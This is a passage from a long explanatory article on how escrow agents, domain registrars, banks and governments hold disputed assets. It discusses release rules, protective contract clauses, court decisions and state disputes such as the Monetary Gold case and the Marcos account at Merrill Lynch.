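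An agent whose offices and property are all in one country should usually follow its own courts and explain this to the foreign judge. A bank with branches in both countries has no safe choice, because either court can punish it. It should show each judge the other's order, ask one of them to change or pause their order, and hold the money in the meantime. Although holding the money may break an order to pay, the bank can still pay a week later, but it may never get the money back once it has paid.

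The parties can prevent much of this by naming in the escrow agreement the courts whose orders count. ICANN's rules for domain name disputes do something similar.

### Ten business days for a domain name

People register domain names through companies called registrars. If someone registers a name that resembles a bank's trademark, the bank can complain under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), or UDRP. A panel of one or three people decides whether the holder registered and used the name in bad faith and had no legitimate interest in it. If so, the panel can cancel the name or transfer it to the bank, but it can't award damages.

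The registrar is in much the same position as an escrow agent, since it controls something two people want. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) require the registrar to lock the name within two business days of a request from the organization handling the complaint, and to do so before telling the holder about the case. The lock stops the holder from transferring the name to someone else or moving it to another registrar, but the website stays up and the holder can keep using the name while the panel decides.

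If the panel rules for the bank, paragraph 4(k) of the policy requires the registrar to wait ten business days and then carry out the decision, unless the holder has sent it official proof of a lawsuit against the bank, such as a court-stamped complaint. If a registrar learned of a decision on Monday, September 13, 2027, the holder would have until September 27 to sue and send the proof. The lawsuit must be in a court whose jurisdiction the bank accepted when it complained, generally where the registrar has its main office or where the holder lives.

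A lawsuit filed in time stops the transfer. The registrar then takes no action until it receives proof that the parties have settled or the holder has dropped the case, or a court order that dismisses the case or denies the holder's right to the name. The policy doesn't require that order to be final, so a holder who loses in the trial court and wants to keep the name during an appeal should ask the court for a stay.

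This puts much more pressure on the loser than a typical software escrow. A software maker can freeze the code with a one-sentence letter, but a domain holder has to start a lawsuit within two weeks. Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, studied 90,153 UDRP disputes and estimated that a trademark owner with a lawyer spends an average of $4,592 per dispute. Legal fees of around $100,000 were common when the parties went on to court in the United States. Fees that high will discourage some holders with good cases as well as those with bad ones.

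The ten-day wait seems to work fairly well. Adjibi and colleagues tracked 29,724 disputed names by watching for changes in the servers they pointed to, which usually indicate a transfer. Only 339 of the names, about 1%, appeared to move before the ten days ended.

Late transfers were a bigger problem, because the policy sets no deadline once the ten days have passed. The median transfer took 24 business days. Of 5,678 names that at least one security tool had flagged as malicious before the decision, nearly half took longer than that, some as long as 80 business days. One flag is weak evidence that a name is dangerous, but a winner shouldn't have to wait four months even for a harmless one. An escrow agreement that accepts a ruling should therefore set both an earliest and a latest date for the agent to release the stake.

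ICANN is considering a change for complaints by intergovernmental organizations, which don't want to give up their immunity from lawsuits. Under its June 2026 draft, a domain holder who lost to one of them would have ten business days to request arbitration instead of suing. The registrar would then wait for the arbitrators' decision and carry it out within five business days. ICANN's *Proposed Implementation of the IGO-INGO Curative Rights Policy Recommendations* (2026) summarizes the 17 comments it received. One critic thought ten business days was too short, and others complained the draft had dropped a planned pause for court proceedings. ICANN was still reviewing the comments in September.

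### Letters of credit

Banks go further than registrars and often pay before anybody has ruled on the dispute. In a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as an invoice and a shipping receipt. If the documents match the letter, the bank pays the seller and then collects from the buyer, who arranged the letter. If the goods are bad, the buyer has to sue the seller, who already has the money.

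In *O'Meara*, a 1925 New York case, the court held that a bank had to pay on matching documents despite reasonable doubts about the quality of the goods (Flint 2019, *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the UCC*). Five years earlier, another New York court had criticized an order blocking a bank's payment over a breach of contract, because it thought a mere breach did not justify interfering.

The main exception is fraud. The text in the New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014) covers forged or materially fraudulent documents, and payments that would help the seller commit a material fraud. A judge can stop the bank from paying only after making four findings:

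1. The law on payment obligations that the bank has already accepted doesn't prohibit the order.
2. Anyone the order might hurt has adequate protection against loss.
3. The buyer meets the state's usual requirements for such an order.
4. The buyer will more likely than not prove the forgery or fraud, and the person demanding payment isn't one of the people the law protects, such as another bank that paid in good faith without knowing of the fraud.

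The official comments in Justia's *2019 New Mexico Statutes* (2019) illustrate "material" fraud with a seller who promises 1,000 barrels of salad oil and knowingly invoices for all of them after delivering fewer. A court should stop the payment if the seller delivered only five barrels, but not if the seller delivered 998 and the missing two don't matter to the deal, even though that invoice may be fraudulent. The fraud has to be serious enough that the seller has no "colorable" right to the money. Meeting this test is far harder for the buyer than writing an objection letter to an escrow agent.

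A bank that suspects fraud doesn't need a court order to refuse payment, but it is liable to the seller if it can't prove the fraud. If it pays in good faith, the buyer normally has no claim against it. According to the comments, most banks can therefore be expected to pay unless a court stops them. Letters of credit often adopt the UCP, a set of international banking rules. The UCP contains no fraud exception, but American courts can still stop payment under a letter that adopts it, according to FindLaw's *Letter of Credit Litigation*.

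Interpleader, usually the safest course for an escrow agent, is mostly closed to these banks. According to the comments in Justia, courts should be as hostile to interpleader as they are to orders blocking payment. This makes sense because the seller agreed to ship the goods on the understanding that it would be paid before any dispute was argued. If the bank could deposit the money with a court whenever the buyer complained, the letter of credit would protect the seller little better than an ordinary escrow.

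### Who holds the asset while the argument continues

| Arrangement | When the holder releases | Who has the asset during the remaining dispute | Who has to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with a final-order clause | After a ruling nobody can appeal | The agent | Usually the party that wants the stake |
| UDRP | Ten business days after a panel decision for the trademark owner | The domain holder if it sues in time, otherwise the trademark owner | The domain holder |
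| Letter of credit | When the documents match | The seller | The buyer |

The domain system and letters of credit can work quickly because a mistake is usually reversible. A court can order the return of a domain name, and a solvent seller can repay money. But a company that loses its main web address for a year may permanently lose customers, and a buyer's judgment against a bankrupt seller may be worthless.

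For the $20,000, the parties could borrow from the domain rule and agree that the title company pays ten business days after a first-instance judgment, unless the loser has appealed and posted security for the cost of the delay. A seller with a serious appeal could keep the money frozen, but a letter alone wouldn't be enough. The same clause would be much riskier for a software maker, which can't get a secret back by winning an appeal.

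## What protects the agent, and where the protection stops

An agent that follows the wrong letter or ruling can owe far more than it earned, so escrow agreements usually include a page or two of terms to protect it. The FindLaw form from the Destron Fearing sale, in which Wells Fargo held $3.7 million, has nearly all the common terms. They protect the bank well when it waits, but much less if it pays the wrong side.

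### The protective terms

The form limits the bank's duties to those "expressly set forth" in it. The bank has a copy of the purchase agreement only to look up defined terms, and has no duties under that agreement. The form also states that the bank is not a fiduciary. Chicago Title's form describes the agent's duties as "purely ministerial", meaning they involve no judgment. Courts will usually respect a limit on duties, because most of an agent's duties come from its instructions. Denying fiduciary status is less reliable in states such as Texas and California, where the courts impose that status themselves.

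The bank can rely on any paper it believes to be genuine "without further inquiry" into whether the signer had authority. Each party supplies specimen signatures in advance so that a clerk can compare them with the signature on an instruction. If a forger copies one well enough, the loss will probably fall on a party rather than on the bank. This protection also gives the bank less reason to make the phone call that would catch the forger.

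If the bank is unsure what to do, it can notify both sides and consult a lawyer, and the two sides split the lawyer's bill. The bank isn't liable for following the lawyer's advice in good faith. When two claimants are fighting over the money, the lawyer will nearly always advise the bank to wait.

The exculpation clause gives the agent most of its protection. The bank isn't liable for anything it does or fails to do unless it is guilty of "gross negligence or willful misconduct". BIMCO's shipping form makes the agent liable for ordinary negligence too. An agreement in the files of the Colorado Department of Natural Resources also covers ordinary negligence, but only if a court finds that the agent's negligence or willful misconduct was the "sole cause" of the loss. In a release dispute, somebody else has usually contributed to the loss by demanding money they had no right to, so this agent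 could be careless and still owe nothing.

Two more terms limit how much Wells Fargo can owe. It never has to pay for "special, indirect or consequential" losses, such as lost profits, and never owes more than the deposit was worth when it arrived. Unlike the exculpation clause, these limits have no exception for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The cap hardly matters for cash, but if the deposit were shares that had since tripled in value, the owner could recover only a third of what it had lost.

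These terms bind only the people who signed the agreement. The Dromys, who sued Stewart Title over the hotel money, had not signed anything with it. An agent protects itself against such suits with an indemnity, a promise by the parties to repay its losses and legal costs no matter who sues it. Under the Wells Fargo form, the buyer and the seller make this promise "jointly and severally", so the bank can collect the whole amount from either of them. They don't have to cover losses that a court finally decides were caused primarily by the bank's gross negligence or willful misconduct. In the Colorado Department of Natural Resources agreement, the exception applies only if the agent's fault was the sole cause.

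BIMCO's indemnity has no exceptions. Read literally, it would let an agent that negligently lost $100,000 pay the owner under one clause and claim the money back under another. An English court would probably try to read the two clauses together so that the second didn't cancel the first, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by adding a short exception.

The buyer and seller also share Wells Fargo's fee, and they owe it reasonable extra pay if a "material controversy" arises. If they don't pay, the bank can deduct what they owe from the stake before anyone else gets a share. This protects an agent very well when the stake is $3.7 million in cash, but much less when it is source code, because the agent can't sell part of the code to cover its legal fees.

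Finally, the bank can resign on 15 days' notice, while the parties can remove it only together and on 30 days' notice. If the bank resigns, its duties end only when it hands over the money. The parties have ten days to agree on a successor, which they may not manage if they are already fighting over who owns the money. The bank can then ask a court to appoint one, so resigning during a dispute is mostly a slower way to get to court than interpleader.

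### What courts refuse to enforce

New York courts will enforce a clearly worded clause that excuses ordinary negligence, but not one that excuses gross negligence. In the leading case, the engineer of a Manhattan skyscraper phoned Holmes, the company that monitored its fire alarms, in 1985 to have the service switched back on after building work. Holmes had already done so. The dispatcher got confused and concluded, without asking, that the engineer wanted the service off. When fire signals arrived less than ten minutes later, he ignored them. The owner sued for more than $7 million. Holmes relied on one clause excusing its negligence and another limiting its liability to $250 or 10% of the yearly charge, whichever was less.

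In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp*, Kaye (1992) held for the state's highest court that the exculpation clause would not protect Holmes if it had been grossly negligent, and left for trial whether it had been. An escrow officer who misreads an instruction and doesn't call back makes much the same mistake as the dispatcher, so that mistake may not always count as ordinary negligence.

Still, gross negligence is hard to prove, because it requires conduct that comes close to intentional wrongdoing or shows "reckless indifference to the rights of others". In *Colnaghi*, a 1993 case, the plaintiff alleged that a burglar alarm was "far below professional standards", but the same court ruled for the alarm company without a trial.

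The court later narrowed the rule in *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litig* (Fahey, 2020), which concerned a pool of 5,337 mortgage loans, most of them allegedly worse than Morgan Stanley companies had promised. Under the contracts, the investors' only remedy was to have the bad loans fixed or bought back. Their trustee argued that this limit should not apply in a case of gross negligence. The court disagreed. It held that when the only claim is for breach of contract, gross negligence defeats a clause only if the clause removes all liability or leaves just a nominal sum, such as the $250 in *Sommer*. A clause that leaves a real remedy still applies.

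A cap equal to the value of the stake is clearly more than nominal, so under New York law it could limit liability even for gross negligence, while a cap equal to a $300 fee probably wouldn't. A claimant might get around a cap by suing for more than breach of contract. Kaye noted that the law imposes a duty of care on professionals and on people who hold other people's goods, whatever their contracts provide. New York also treats escrow agents as trustees, which gives the claimant another way to argue that the agent owes a duty apart from the contract.

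Indemnities are even harder to defeat. Barclay Damon's *Indemnification Provision in Alarm Monitoring Contract Valid Despite Unresolved Questions of Fact* (2018) describes a New York appeal decision that let a monitoring company enforce an indemnity against an alarm company, even if the monitoring company had been grossly negligent. Only intentional injury would have defeated the indemnity. An agent in New York that has to pay for its gross negligence may therefore be able to recover the money from the parties, unless the indemnity excludes gross negligence, as the Wells Fargo form does.

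California is stricter. Section 1668 of its Civil Code bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, "willful injury to the person or property of another", or violations of law. A release for ordinary negligence can be valid, but courts strike it down if it affects the public interest, which they judge by six factors. A company that sells escrow services to ordinary house buyers on a printed form runs some risk that its release will fail that test. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's Supreme Court held that releases for gross negligence are generally unenforceable, whatever the transaction.

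Liu (2025), in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, held for a unanimous court that a limit on damages for willful injury is just as invalid as a full release. A Vermont company had hired VanLaw to make the barbecue sauce it sold to Trader Joe's. According to the company, VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly, and the store dropped the original. The company sought $6 million, including lost profits, which the contract ruled out. The rule applies even when both sides are businesses that negotiated the contract, because otherwise they could agree in advance on a price for deliberately harming each other.

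Liu left people free to limit their liability for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. The sauce company's claims included breach of fiduciary duty, and the court assumed without deciding that those claims involved willful injury. Since California treats escrow agents as fiduciaries, an agent that knowingly gives the stake to the wrong person could lose the benefit of its liability cap. If the agent is only deliberately slow to pay, that might be just a breach of contract, in which case the cap would still apply.

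English law lets agents exclude more liability in some ways. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that excused trustees from all liability, even for gross negligence, except in cases of actual fraud. The court also held that no clause can remove a trustee's duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries. But an English stakeholder's relationship with the parties is contractual, so the statutes on unfair contract terms matter more to it. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 protects consumers from unfair terms.

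The main controls in the 1977 Act don't apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. BIMCO's form applies English law if the parties leave the governing law box blank, so a Greek shipowner and a Singaporean charterer who used the form with an agent in Singapore might get no help from the Act.

### Releasing against an objection

Suppose the title company pays the buyer the $20,000 although the seller has objected in writing and the agreement tells it to hold disputed money. If it paid because a clerk misfiled the seller's letter, that would probably be ordinary negligence. The company would then owe nothing under the Wells Fargo wording but would be liable under BIMCO's.

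If the company read the letter and paid anyway because it thought the seller was wrong, it faces a much greater risk of liability. In *Thor 138 N. 6th St. LLC v Goldberg Weprin Finkel Goldstein LLP* (2026), a New York appeal court (the Appellate Division, First Department) defined "willful default" as intending to breach a legal obligation. The company could reply that it honestly believed it was allowed to pay, but that would not be very convincing if the agreement told it to hold the money. CCBJ's *The Public Policy Exception To The Enforceability Of Damage Waiver Clauses* describes tension in New York law over when an intentional breach counts as willful, so the company has some room to argue. In California, the judgment against the lawyer in *Virtanen* was larger than the full sale price.

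The indemnity is unlikely to protect the company either. The company could ask the buyer and the seller, whom it had wronged, to help pay the bill, but under the Wells Fargo form neither would owe anything once a court found that the company's willful misconduct was the main cause of the loss.

An agent is much safer if the person now complaining approved the release. In *Baquerizo v Monasterio*, a New York case, the plaintiffs had specifically authorized the agent to release the funds. The documents alone defeated their claim, partly because the agreement made the agent liable only for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

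### Holding after a ruling

In the *Thor* case, a law firm held a deposit under an agreement between Thor and a company called Tisoped. A trial judge ruled for Thor in March 2018, and Tisoped appealed. Because Tisoped objected to the release of the money, the firm kept it until the appeal court affirmed the ruling in February 2020. The firm paid Thor a month later. Thor sued the firm for breaking the agreement and asked for interest.

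The agreement provided that the firm "may" release the deposit once there was a "final order or judgment", and that the firm wasn't liable for refusing to do so, except for gross negligence or willful default. The Appellate Division, First Department held that "may" gave the firm a choice and that it was entitled to wait for the appeal. Thor had waited just over two years for the money after winning in the trial court, but the firm owed it no interest for the delay. If the agreement had used "shall", Thor would have had a stronger case, but it would still have had to overcome the exculpation clause.

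The protection largely ends when a judge orders the agent itself to pay. The Wells Fargo form protects the bank if it obeys an order that a higher court later cancels, but not if it disobeys one. Michael Wolk faced sanctions after he held on to settlement money despite several court orders.

An agent can wait too long even without an order against it. The Wells Fargo form lets the bank refuse conflicting demands until it has a settlement, a final order or enough security to cover its possible losses. Once the bank has a final order and any proof of finality it is entitled to, it has little excuse for waiting. In *Concordance Healthcare Solutions LLC v Kori Capital Inc*, the New York courts let a claim for breach of contract proceed against an agent that allegedly failed to give a full refund when its agreement required one.

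The ban on consequential damages protects Wells Fargo much more if it wrongly delays a payment than if it pays the wrong person. If the bank kept the seller's $3.7 million six months too long, the seller could probably claim interest, but the ban might prevent it from recovering the profit on a deal it had missed. If the bank instead paid the wrong person, the loss would be the $3.7 million itself, which is a direct loss that the ban doesn't cover.

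### Holding because the agreement is unclear

Agents have the most protection when the agreement is ambiguous. Under the Wells Fargo form, if there is "any ambiguity or uncertainty" in the agreement or in a notice, the bank can choose to do nothing except keep the money until both parties sign an instruction that clears it up. Under Chicago Title's form, if an event that nobody foresaw leaves the agent unsure of its duties, the agent can hold the money until it gets a joint order or a court order, or it can interplead.

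A clause that limits an escrow agent's liability doesn't necessarily prevent a lawsuit. In *390 Kings Hwy., LLC v Maylov* (Appellate Division, Second Department, 2012), a seller claimed a down payment as agreed compensation, and the escrow agent did not hand it over. The contract made her liable only for bad faith, willful disregard of the contract or gross negligence. The seller hadn't shown any of these and the agent hadn't ruled them out, so the court refused to rule for the seller without a trial or to dismiss the case. The agent was still a defendant more than two years after the trial judge first declined to decide the case.

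An agent also shouldn't treat a right to hold the money as permission to ignore the problem. If one phone call would clear up an ambiguous instruction, as it would have in *Gardenhire*, an agent that holds the money for a year without calling could be accused of acting in bad faith.

### Why the agent freezes

Suppose the title company charges a $300 fee and is 98% sure that the buyer cancelled in time. If it pays the buyer and is wrong, it owes the seller $20,000 and spends $5,000 on legal fees that nobody reimburses. If it holds the money for a year, the agreement protects it and the parties cover its costs. Whoever is entitled to the money loses $1,000 in interest during that year.

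| The company's choice | Its result if the buyer is right | Its result if the seller is right | Cost to the rightful owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the buyer now | Earns $300 | Loses $24,700 | Nothing if that is the buyer. The seller has to recover $20,000. |
| Hold for a year | Earns $300 | Earns $300 | $1,000 |

On average, paying loses the company $200, while holding earns it $300. Even if the company were 99.9% sure, paying would earn it $275 on average, still less than holding. Under a form like Wells Fargo's, which pays the agent extra for a controversy, holding could earn the company more than $300.

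The buyer and seller together would be better off if the company paid. Paying carries a 2% chance that the money goes to the wrong person, which is an average loss of $400 before the seller recovers anything. Waiting is certain to cost one of them $1,000.

People usually defend this design by saying that agents would charge more or refuse the work if they had to pay for honest mistakes about who was right. This is true, but the increase might be modest for small deposits. Suppose one escrow in 50 led to a dispute and the agent chose wrongly in a tenth of those disputes. If each mistake cost $25,000, that would add $50 to the $300 fee, plus the cost of hiring people able to judge the disputes. For an escrow of $3.7 million, it would add at least $7,400, and a single mistake might bankrupt a small firm.

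A better defense is that nobody hired the agent as a judge. It can't make witnesses testify, the parties couldn't appeal its decision, and it may depend on one side for future business. A title company might work with the same developer every month and a particular house buyer once in ten years. If the company could decide disputes, the buyer would have good reason to worry, however honest it was.

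The objection is that waiting harms whichever party needs the asset. Suppose the hospital loses $30,000 a month without the source code for its scheduling software, and arbitration will take six months. Even if the software company is certain to lose, it could demand almost $180,000 to sign a joint instruction today, and the hospital might rationally pay. The agent has done nothing wrong, but its caution gives the company this bargaining power. An arbitrator could reduce that power by making the company pay for the delay, if the software contract allows it.

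A default outcome like the one in Turofsky's house contracts is a better way to limit a freeze than making agents bolder, which would bring back the problem of private judging. Escrow.com's *General Escrow Instructions* include a default for online sales. If a buyer sends goods back and the seller rejects the return, they have a period to negotiate, then 14 days to start arbitration. If neither starts arbitration, Escrow.com returns the buyer's money, minus certain costs, without deciding whether the goods were damaged.

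The parties can also give the agent a reason to pay promptly once the dispute is over. The release clause could require the agent to pay within five business days of receiving a listed document, such as a final order, protect it fully if it does, and charge it interest for each day it is late. The agent would then lose money by paying late, but it would still have no reason to guess before the document arrives who should be paid.

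## When the rival claimants are states

Interpleader and final orders work because a court can bind everyone who claims the stake. When a claimant is a country, there may be no such court. Under sovereign immunity, one country's courts generally can't hear a case against another country unless that country consents or an exception applies, such as the one for ordinary commercial dealings. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between countries, also needs the consent of any country whose legal responsibility it is asked to decide.

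An agent holding property that rival states claim can therefore ask them for a joint instruction, go to court, and still not find out who should receive the property. In the best-known case, the holders kept a disputed stock of gold for 42 years after the ICJ declined to decide who should have it.

### The gold from Rome

On September 16, 1943, German forces took 2,338.7565 kilograms of gold from Rome. It was the reserve of the National Bank of Albania, a company founded in 1925, mainly by Italian investors, to issue Albania's banknotes. After the war, the United States, Britain and France pooled the gold they recovered from Germany so they could divide it, in proportion to their losses, among the countries Germany had robbed. They set up a commission in Brussels to handle the claims.

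Albania and Italy both claimed the gold from Rome. The commission withdrew its provisional decision because it felt unable to settle the disputed questions. It referred the claims to the three governments, which signed an agreement in Washington on April 25, 1951. *Looted Gold* (UK Foreign Office, 1951) reproduces the agreement and a statement of what would happen afterwards.

Under the agreement, the President of the ICJ would choose an arbitrator to advise whether the gold had belonged to Albania, to Italy or to neither. The three governments promised to accept the answer. A government that didn't reply to the arbitrator's invitation within 30 days would lose its right to take part, so no government could stop the case by staying silent. The arbitrator's fee would come out of the gold pool.

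This was sensible drafting, because the holders couldn't judge the claims themselves and had bound themselves to follow the decision of someone who could. But the arbitrator could decide only which country had lost the gold to Germany, and two other claims to it had nothing to do with the looting.

Britain wanted the gold as payment of a debt Albania owed it. In 1946 two British warships had struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off the Albanian coast, and 44 sailors had died. The ICJ held Albania responsible and in 1949 ordered it to pay £843,947, but Albania had offered only a token sum. Italy's other claim arose from a January 1945 law under which Albania confiscated the National Bank's assets without compensation. The Italian government held most of the bank's shares.

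The statement set a default outcome for these claims. If the arbitrator found for Albania, the three governments would deliver the gold to Britain unless Albania or Italy applied to the ICJ within 90 days. Albania could ask the court whether the delivery to Britain was proper. Italy could ask it to rule on the confiscation and on whether Italy's claim or Britain's had priority. The three governments agreed to appear as defendants and to follow the court's decision.

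Britain was therefore one of the holders, one of the claimants and the party that would collect if nobody else acted.

### A finding for Albania

The arbitrator, a Swiss jurist, found for Albania on February 20, 1953, even though Albania was the only government that had not appointed a representative or answered his letter (Sauser-Hall 1953, *Gold Looted by Germany from Rome in 1943*).

The case depended on what "belonging" meant. The postwar agreement promised a share of the pool to any country that had lost gold "belonging to it", but this gold had belonged to the National Bank, a private company, and not to either government. Sauser-Hall reasoned that private banks issued the money in many countries, so a strict reading would have denied those countries the restitution the agreement was meant to give them. He chose a looser meaning of "belong", closer to "relate". The gold had backed Albania's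 banknotes when the Germans took it, so it counted as Albanian for this purpose.

France argued that neither Albania nor Italy had a valid claim. Sauser-Hall rejected this because it would have left no one to receive the gold. Britain argued that the gold belonged to Albania, a finding it needed to collect the debt Albania owed it. Sauser-Hall did not examine whether Britain had a right to the gold, and noted that any delivery to Britain would be provisional because Albania or Italy could still challenge it at the ICJ.

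Italy applied to the ICJ on May 19, two days before the 90 days ended on May 21. Albania did nothing. In October, Italy asked the court to decide first whether it had the power to hear Italy's own claim. In a pleading published in the court's *Case of the Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943*, Italy argued that it had never agreed to the 1951 statement and had applied only because of what the three governments might do with the gold if it missed the deadline.

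### Why the ICJ refused to decide

On June 15, the International Court of Justice (1954) held unanimously, in a judgment also titled *Case of the Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943*, that it could not decide Italy's claim. To give Italy the gold, it would first have had to find that Albania's 1945 law broke international law and that Albania owed Italy compensation. Albania had not agreed to let the court decide either point.

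Britain argued that Albania's consent wasn't necessary because the only question was whether Albania's share should go to Britain or Italy, and both were in court. Two further arguments for going ahead were that Albania could have asked to join the case and that the judgment would not bind it if it stayed away. The ICJ rejected all of these because Albania's legal interests "would form the very subject-matter of the decision". By thirteen votes to one, it also declined to rank Italy's claim against Britain's, because it could not establish that Italy had a claim.

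If the ICJ had accepted the British argument, any two countries could have asked a court to divide a third country's property between them and called it a dispute about priority. The argument still has some appeal, because Albania had ignored every invitation to defend its interests.

Britain also tried to rely on the default, arguing that Italy had missed the deadline because a country that disputes the ICJ's power to hear its own claim has not really applied to the court. The ICJ disagreed, holding that the application was valid when Italy filed it and would remain so unless Italy withdrew it. Britain had earlier asked for a declaration that it was entitled to the gold, but left this out of its final requests, so the ICJ did not rule on it.

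Italy had applied in time, which on a literal reading stopped the gold from going to Britain. But the application had produced no decision, and the statement had no provision for what the holders should do in that case. The 1951 drafters could have foreseen the problem, because Albania had not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. The Escrow London software form has a similar gap.

### Three holders, three vetoes

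Only the three governments could now release the gold. Their commission's decisions had to be unanimous, according to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, an account of the postwar recovery of looted gold.

Britain and Italy looked for a compromise. Summaries of British Foreign Office files published by History Commons show that Britain was willing to divide the gold, but France would not agree to a distribution because Italy had not legally established its claim. Italy was reluctant to challenge Albania in court because relations between the two countries had recently improved. History Commons' *UK Government's Claim to Albanian Monetary Gold*, a file from 1955, also covers how the British public might react if the government gave up part of a claim based on an ICJ judgment.

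In February 1980 a British minister told Parliament that there were several claims to the gold and that its return "does not depend on the British Government alone" (Hansard, 1980). This was true, but another minister said in 1990 that Britain itself would agree to a release only when Albania had paid the Corfu Channel award (Hansard, 1990). The United States wanted compensation for property that Albania had taken from Americans.

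The holders began to settle after communism fell in Albania. On May 8, 1992, Britain agreed to approve the delivery of about 1,574 kilograms of gold, and Albania agreed to pay Britain $2 million. *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement* (1992), a U.S. State Department cable from the embassy in London, describes the bargaining. The British negotiator asked his Albanian counterpart to suggest a figure, but the Albanian asked him to name one instead. The British negotiator warned that he would not haggle and wrote down $2 million, which the Albanian accepted immediately. They spent much longer on how to express regret for the sinking.

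Britain's consent wasn't enough to release the gold. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S.-Albanian Claims Settlement Agreement* (1995) required Albania to pay another $2 million at the same moment it received the gold. France approved the release in February 1996, as Barber (1996) reported in *pounds 6.5m in war gold returns to Albania 49 years*. Albania was paid on October 29, 1996, according to the U.S. State Department's *Tripartite Gold Commission (TGC)* (1997).

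Albania received about two-thirds of what the Germans had taken, because the pool was too small to meet every country's claim in full. At the State Department's 1997 valuation of the pool's remaining gold, Albania's share was worth about $17 million. Albania had promised $4 million to two of the three holders to get the gold.

The long freeze had some use for Britain, which would probably never have collected anything if the holders had released the gold in 1954. Gold also loses nothing by sitting in a vault. But the arrangement let each holder demand payment in return for its consent, including payment for claims that no arbitrator had linked to the gold. The unanimity rule did protect Albania in one way, because it stopped Britain from paying itself without the other holders' consent.

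### A broker without a judgment

Merrill Lynch, an American broker, was in a more ordinary position because it claimed none of the disputed money. In 1972 Ferdinand Marcos, then president of the Philippines, set up a Panamanian company called Arelma, which deposited $2 million with the broker in New York. By 2000 the account held about $35 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Republic of Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008) describes the two main claims. A group of 9,539 victims of human rights abuses under Marcos had won a judgment of nearly $2 billion against his estate and wanted to collect from the account. The Philippine government relied on a 1955 law under which property that an official gains by misusing public office belongs to the state from the moment he takes it. If the government was right, the money had never been Marcos's, and the victims probably had no claim to it.

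The government asked Merrill Lynch to move the money into escrow at the Philippine National Bank until a Philippine anti-corruption court, the Sandiganbayan, decided who owned it. Merrill Lynch filed an interpleader suit instead. Manuel Real, the judge who had tried the victims' case, directed the firm to sue in his court in Hawaii, although its lawyer argued that New York would be more appropriate.

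The government claimed sovereign immunity, and an appeals court agreed that the government could not be made a party. Judge Real went ahead without it and gave the whole account to the victims. The appeals court affirmed, partly because it thought the government's claim was too late under New York law.

The Supreme Court reversed and ordered the suit dismissed. Under Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if somebody who should be in a case can't be joined, the judge must decide whether the case can fairly continue without them. Justice Kennedy held that a case must be dismissed if the missing party is an immune state, its claim is not frivolous and a ruling could harm its interests. The lower courts had erred in deciding that the government's claim would fail. Immunity would give a state little protection if a court could rule on its claim just because it had declined to appear.

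The dismissal left Merrill Lynch holding the account, with no ruling on who should get it. Kennedy thought the dismissal would give the firm some protection, because the firm could seek dismissal on the same ground if another claimant sued. This reduced the risk of paying twice, but a holder usually interpleads so that it can give up the property.

Justices Stevens and Souter would have kept the suit alive and given the Sandiganbayan a reasonable time to rule. Stevens pointed out that the government would eventually need an American court's help, since the money was in New York. Its immunity therefore protected its choice of when and where to argue, rather than sparing it from having to pay. A pause with a time limit seems better for a holder, because it would have kept some pressure on the government. The majority allowed for a new suit if the Philippine court could not or would not rule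 within a reasonable time.

The Sandiganbayan ruled for the government in 2009. The Philippine Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012, and it became final in 2014. Meanwhile, a representative of the victims tried to collect from the account through New York's state courts in *Swezey v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith, Inc.* (2012). New York's highest court held that this suit could not continue without the Philippines either.

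In 2015 the government asked the US Attorney General to help enforce its own court's forfeiture judgment under a federal statute, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Federal Statute Relating to Foreign Judgments*, which put the account at $40 million. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against the victims in August 2025, in *In re: Enforcement of Philippine Forfeiture Judgment*. In December the victims asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, 25 years after Merrill Lynch first interpleaded. The title of the 2025 case describes the assets as "formerly held" at Merrill Lynch, so the broker no longer held them by then.

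Immunity gave the Philippines an advantage that a private claimant would not have had. The country could prevent American courts from ruling against it, obtain a judgment at home and then ask an American court to enforce that judgment. The victims had to accept whatever the American courts decided. An agent that takes a deposit in which a state may have an interest should expect the same imbalance unless the state gives up its immunity beforehand.

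### Two boards for one central bank

Sometimes two groups claim to act for the same state. The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. Nicolás Maduro stayed in power as president after a disputed election in 2018, but in February 2019 Britain recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president. Each man appointed a board to run the central bank, and the two boards gave the Bank of England conflicting instructions.

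The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that English courts must accept the British government's statement about whom it recognizes as a foreign head of state. The courts therefore had to treat Guaidó as president in the dispute over the gold. Venezuelan courts had annulled his appointments, but the High Court refused to recognize those rulings in July 2022, and the Court of Appeal upheld its decision the following year.

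By then, opposition legislators in Venezuela had voted to end Guaidó's interim government. The board he appointed had won in court, but his office no longer existed. The gold was still in London in January 2026, when American forces seized Maduro.

A decision by Britain's foreign ministry mattered much more in this dispute than the contract between the two central banks. An escrow agreement with a state should therefore specify how the agent will recognize the state's representative if two people claim the role. One possible test is which delegation the United Nations General Assembly has seated. The Assembly had seated Maduro's delegation for Venezuela, so this test would have led to the opposite result. Agreeing on a test may be hard, but it will be much harder once there are two governments.

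### Obeying one country's law and breaking another's

Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, knows who its customer is, but European law forbids it to follow that customer's instructions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned transactions involving the reserves of Russia's central bank, of which Euroclear held roughly €190 billion.

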